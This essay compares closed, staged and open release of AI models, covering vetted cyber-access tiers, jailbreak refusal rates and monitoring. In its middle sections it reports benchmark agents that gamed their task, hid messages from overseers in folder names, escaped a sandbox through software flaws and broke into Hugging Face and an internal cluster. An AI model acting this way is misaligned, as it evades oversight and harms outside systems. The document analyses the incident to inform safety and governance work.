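Publishing only part of a model doesn't work well as a substitute for keeping it closed. Microsoft researchers released their chatbot DialoGPT without the last piece of code needed to produce text because they worried about offensive output. The chatbot didn't work without that code, but anyone who found a replacement online could run it in full, including its offensive output.

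Under structured access, a developer can monitor use of its model and withdraw abilities while other companies sell products based on it. Shevlane's main example is GPT-3, which outside companies could build on after OpenAI approved their plans. OpenAI was likely to accept a chatbot that answered only mathematics questions but wanted to avoid an open-ended one. Refusing outside plug-ins adds protection against the malicious packages and carelessly built servers that third parties sometimes supply.

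### The staged release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI applied this approach to GPT-6 Astra's ability to attack computer systems. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the company's August warning that the model might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if it can either find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal.

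OpenAI released Astra with safeguards against such requests and at first let only a small group of testers use its advanced cyber features. It planned to give approved defenders access through Daybreak Blue, one of two tiers in its programme for security work. Daybreak Blue mainly offers general-purpose models. The other tier, Daybreak Red, offers models trained for cybersecurity. Business Standard's *OpenAI expands Daybreak with GPT-5.6-Cyber amid AI cyber breaches* lists conditions of entry including identity checks, monitoring and legal declarations about intended use.

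The tiers made a large difference with an earlier generation of models. In OpenAI's internal test of sensitive requests, such as bypassing a login, GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95%. The general-purpose GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% with its standard safeguards and only 2% through Daybreak Blue, the lower tier.

In a set of jailbreak tests, which try to trick a model into giving forbidden help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and Sol refused 59%. As with hostile emails, an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt against Astra had an independent 8.5% chance of working, an attacker who made ten attempts would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. But OpenAI also has classifiers that check requests and answers, and it can close an account after the first few attempts, which nobody can do when the model runs on the attacker's own computer.

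The safeguards also stop some legitimate work. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI warned that the safeguards might interrupt long tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. ChatGPT and Codex can ask the user to review a flagged action, but a task running through the API stops.

OpenAI has since widened access in stages. In August it expanded a programme that lets approved security companies build its cyber models into their own products (OpenAI, *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands*, 2026). On 5 November, OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduced a specialised successor, initially for a limited number of Daybreak Red customers. The Grok Build agreement of 2 December widened access to Astra itself, but not necessarily to its restricted cyber features.

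Some security researchers object that the limits on Daybreak Blue put defenders at a disadvantage, because attackers can use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) relays this complaint from TechCrunch. Restricting a model protects people only while attackers have nothing comparable, and OpenAI expects other developers' models, including open ones, to catch up with its own soon.

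A delay can still be valuable if defenders use it. OpenAI gives this reason for vetted access in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). GPT-6 Cyber found at least 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser, which OpenAI reported and the browser's maker fixed. Attackers who later get a similar model can't use flaws that have already been fixed.

### The July intrusion at Hugging Face

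Restricting customers' access doesn't control what a model does inside the company that built it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets, while OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to test how well its models could exploit known software flaws. The model mainly responsible was an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

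Each agent worked in a sandbox that was supposed to have no internet access, but it could install software through a package service that OpenAI ran on its own computers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models, and that some tasks were impossible. Agents that got stuck on these looked for ways to cheat. They found they could leave messages for each other in the package service, and they used previously unknown flaws in it to reach the internet.

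METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated the agents' behaviour with a researcher from Redwood Research. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. They had already worked out how to produce the answers the benchmark required, but wrongly inferred that the scoring program would check how they got them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring program worked. OpenAI's version of the program made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

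OpenAI's technical report gives the sequence of events and the company's response.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Left messages in the package service and reached the internet during training | One team noticed, but the leaders who later handled the incident did not know how significant it was |
| 27 June | Scanned the internal research network | Staff investigated an alert and advised that the test need not stop |
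| 4–7 July | Overloaded the package service | Rebuilt the service and resumed cyber tests |
| 8–10 July | Set up a new message board, regained internet access and found exposed Hugging Face login credentials | Did not detect the renewed activity |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Did not detect the intrusion |
| 19–20 July | Gained administrator access to an OpenAI computing cluster | Investigated an alert, stopped the tests and found the link to Hugging Face |
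| 25 July | | Stopped all training and use of the internal model |

Hugging Face discovered and contained the attack before OpenAI knew about it. It disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI said five days later that its own models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

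This happened at other times that year. In May, agents in separate training runs had also used exposed Hugging Face credentials, and in July an agent broke into an application that another company's customer was running on the cloud platform Modal. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) points to earlier signs that OpenAI missed or did not act on.

The intrusion did not involve a public plug-in market or instructions from an outside user. Closing the core would have excluded outside plug-in authors, but a capable model, a general set of tools and a goal the model could not reach honestly were enough for the intrusion to happen. A developer that keeps third parties out of its plug-in directory can also still have their software on its computers. The agents exploited flaws in package software made by another company, JFrog.

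In some respects, the internal model had less protection than OpenAI's public products. OpenAI had switched off safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. When it later reproduced the test conditions, it found that ChatGPT's usual harness and instructions could make attempts to compromise infrastructure more than 100 times rarer. It also estimated that its newer monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. These are the company's own findings, made in hindsight, but they suggest that much of a system's safety can depend on its harness and monitoring.

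### What OpenAI's pause shows about control

A defender of closed development can reply that OpenAI was at least able to shut down the internal model and lock away its weights. If it had published those weights, other people could have kept running their copies.

OpenAI also slowed its work on other models. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for the company's latest models intended for release. OpenAI held back its largest planned run until 28 August while it isolated its systems more strictly and extended its monitoring. The new monitoring requires ongoing computing power, equal to about 20% of what the monitored model activity uses.

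OpenAI's power to pause came from controlling the weights and the training computers. It did not need to close its plug-in directory or stop selling API access to do any of this. A developer can keep that power while admitting outside tools, but it gives up much of it for every version whose weights it publishes.

The response to the 27 June alert showed that people who can stop a test may not decide to. OpenAI has since changed the rule for its most serious alerts, and staff are now expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* also requires safeguards during the development of a Critical model, whether or not the company plans to release it.

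OpenAI reports that Astra behaves better than its predecessor, Sol. In simulated tests based on the hardest ExploitGym tasks, Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of attempts when it ran without production safeguards, and Astra never did. But OpenAI designed the test around an incident it already understood, so the result is weaker evidence about how Astra would behave in situations nobody has foreseen.

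### Drexler's case for bounded services

Drexler proposed a different source of safety in *Reframing Superintelligence*. If developers divide work among services with limited tasks, people can inspect what each service receives and produces. For example, a service that translates hospital letters takes in a letter and returns a translation. It doesn't need a web browser, a memory of last week's patients or permission to send email. If it requests any of these, an inspector knows something is wrong. A separately built service can also check its translations.

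This argument supports modular systems whether one company or many supply the parts. It is also a reason to prefer tools over a larger core model, because people can read a request sent to a calendar tool more easily than they can interpret billions of weights.

The advantage shrinks if a capable core model is allowed to choose freely among the tools. In a fixed procedure, the developer knows which service runs next. But a model that chooses one of ten tools at each of 20 steps can produce 10^20 sequences of calls, without counting differences in what it writes in each request. As with combinations of plug-ins, inspecting each tool separately is not enough.

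For example, OpenAI's package service was meant only to deliver software, and people could see what operations it offered, but agents used it as a message board by encoding messages in folder names. Drexler argued that developers could prevent AI systems from colluding by making them different from each other and limiting what they share. OpenAI meant its agents to be isolated, but many ran on the same model and all used the same service.

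Drexler could fairly answer that this was not his design, because OpenAI had given persistent agents open-ended tasks and powerful tools. A system of services with short tasks, narrow permissions and no shared storage would have offered fewer opportunities. It would also be less useful for work whose steps nobody knows in advance, so customers may choose the more capable agent, as Branwen predicts in his essay.

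### Concentration and the spread of dangerous abilities

If only a few companies have the strongest models, a failure at one of them can affect very many users. Suppose each developer has a 1% chance of a serious failure in a given year. If one developer supplies everyone, there is a 1% chance that all users are affected that year. If five developers each supply a fifth of the users and their failures are independent, the average share of users affected is still 1%, but the chance that all users are affected in the same year falls to one in 10 billion.

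Misuse works differently, because an attacker can look for the least careful supplier. The chance that at least one of the five fails is

1 − 0.99^5 ≈ 4.9%

Having several suppliers makes a failure that hits everyone much less likely, but gives an attacker more chances to obtain a dangerous ability. Suppliers' failures aren't independent, though, because developers use similar training methods and much of the same software. Which risk matters more depends on the ability. For ordinary office work, dependence on a single supplier is probably the greater concern. For an ability that lets one person attack critical systems, the greater concern may be that an attacker needs only one lax supplier to obtain it.

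Concentration also means that fewer outsiders can notice a problem. This is a central concern of *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a 2025 report on internal deployment by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. Developers can use their strongest models internally long before the public sees them, including to speed up their own AI research. The report warns that a company could lose control of such a model without outsiders noticing, or that a small group could use it to gain a great deal of power. It recommends extending safety policies to internal use and sharing some information with governments. The Hugging Face intrusion supports part of the first warning, since the main model was internal and OpenAI was slow to recognise what its agents were doing.

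A closed developer also decides who can use the strongest abilities. Under Daybreak, OpenAI judges who counts as a trusted defender and has a commercial interest in the result. Shevlane acknowledges this problem and suggests that governments or independent bodies could set the rules for access. He also doubts that publishing a model would distribute power evenly. Anyone can buy handcuffs, but they mainly help police, who already have the legal power to arrest people. Similarly, software for monitoring workers helps employers more than employees, even if both can download it.

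Publishing a model lets anyone use it without giving them a say in how others use it. Public rules for access could give them that say. Until such rules exist, structured access leaves most of these decisions with the developer. Shevlane's proposals are meant to remedy this concentration of control, and they don't show that it is harmless.

### Outside evaluators inside the companies

A developer can keep its core closed and still let more people examine it by placing independent evaluators inside the company. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed Anthropic to this in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

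METR's investigation in August shows some of what outsiders can learn and what limits their work. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and received more than a thousand full transcripts. OpenAI set the period they could examine, and the investigation did not cover the company's response or planned remedies. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published report. METR says the company removed nothing important to the report's conclusions apart from what the report notes. METR accepted no payment but used about $400,000 in free API credits.

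METR also acknowledges considering how its report might affect other companies' willingness to invite investigators. That is a difficult position for a watchdog, because a company that dislikes the findings can decline to invite it back. One reader of the LessWrong forum version, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, argued for access and editorial independence like that of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents. If companies won't agree, the reader wrote, legislators should consider requiring it after serious incidents.

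METR has since called for deeper investigations. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists questions such as whether particular training runs caused the behaviour and whether the developer's remedies would work. METR expects a full inquiry to take weeks or months.

Evaluators working permanently inside a company would not have to wait for an invitation. They might see an alert like the one on 27 June in time to stop the test, and could compare the company's public claims with its internal records. Their effect would depend on whether they could examine internal-only models, publish without the company's approval and require a response to their warnings. Even with those powers, they would improve oversight of the developer without giving the public any say over who may use the model. No clear public evidence yet shows that permanent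 evaluators have started work at either company.
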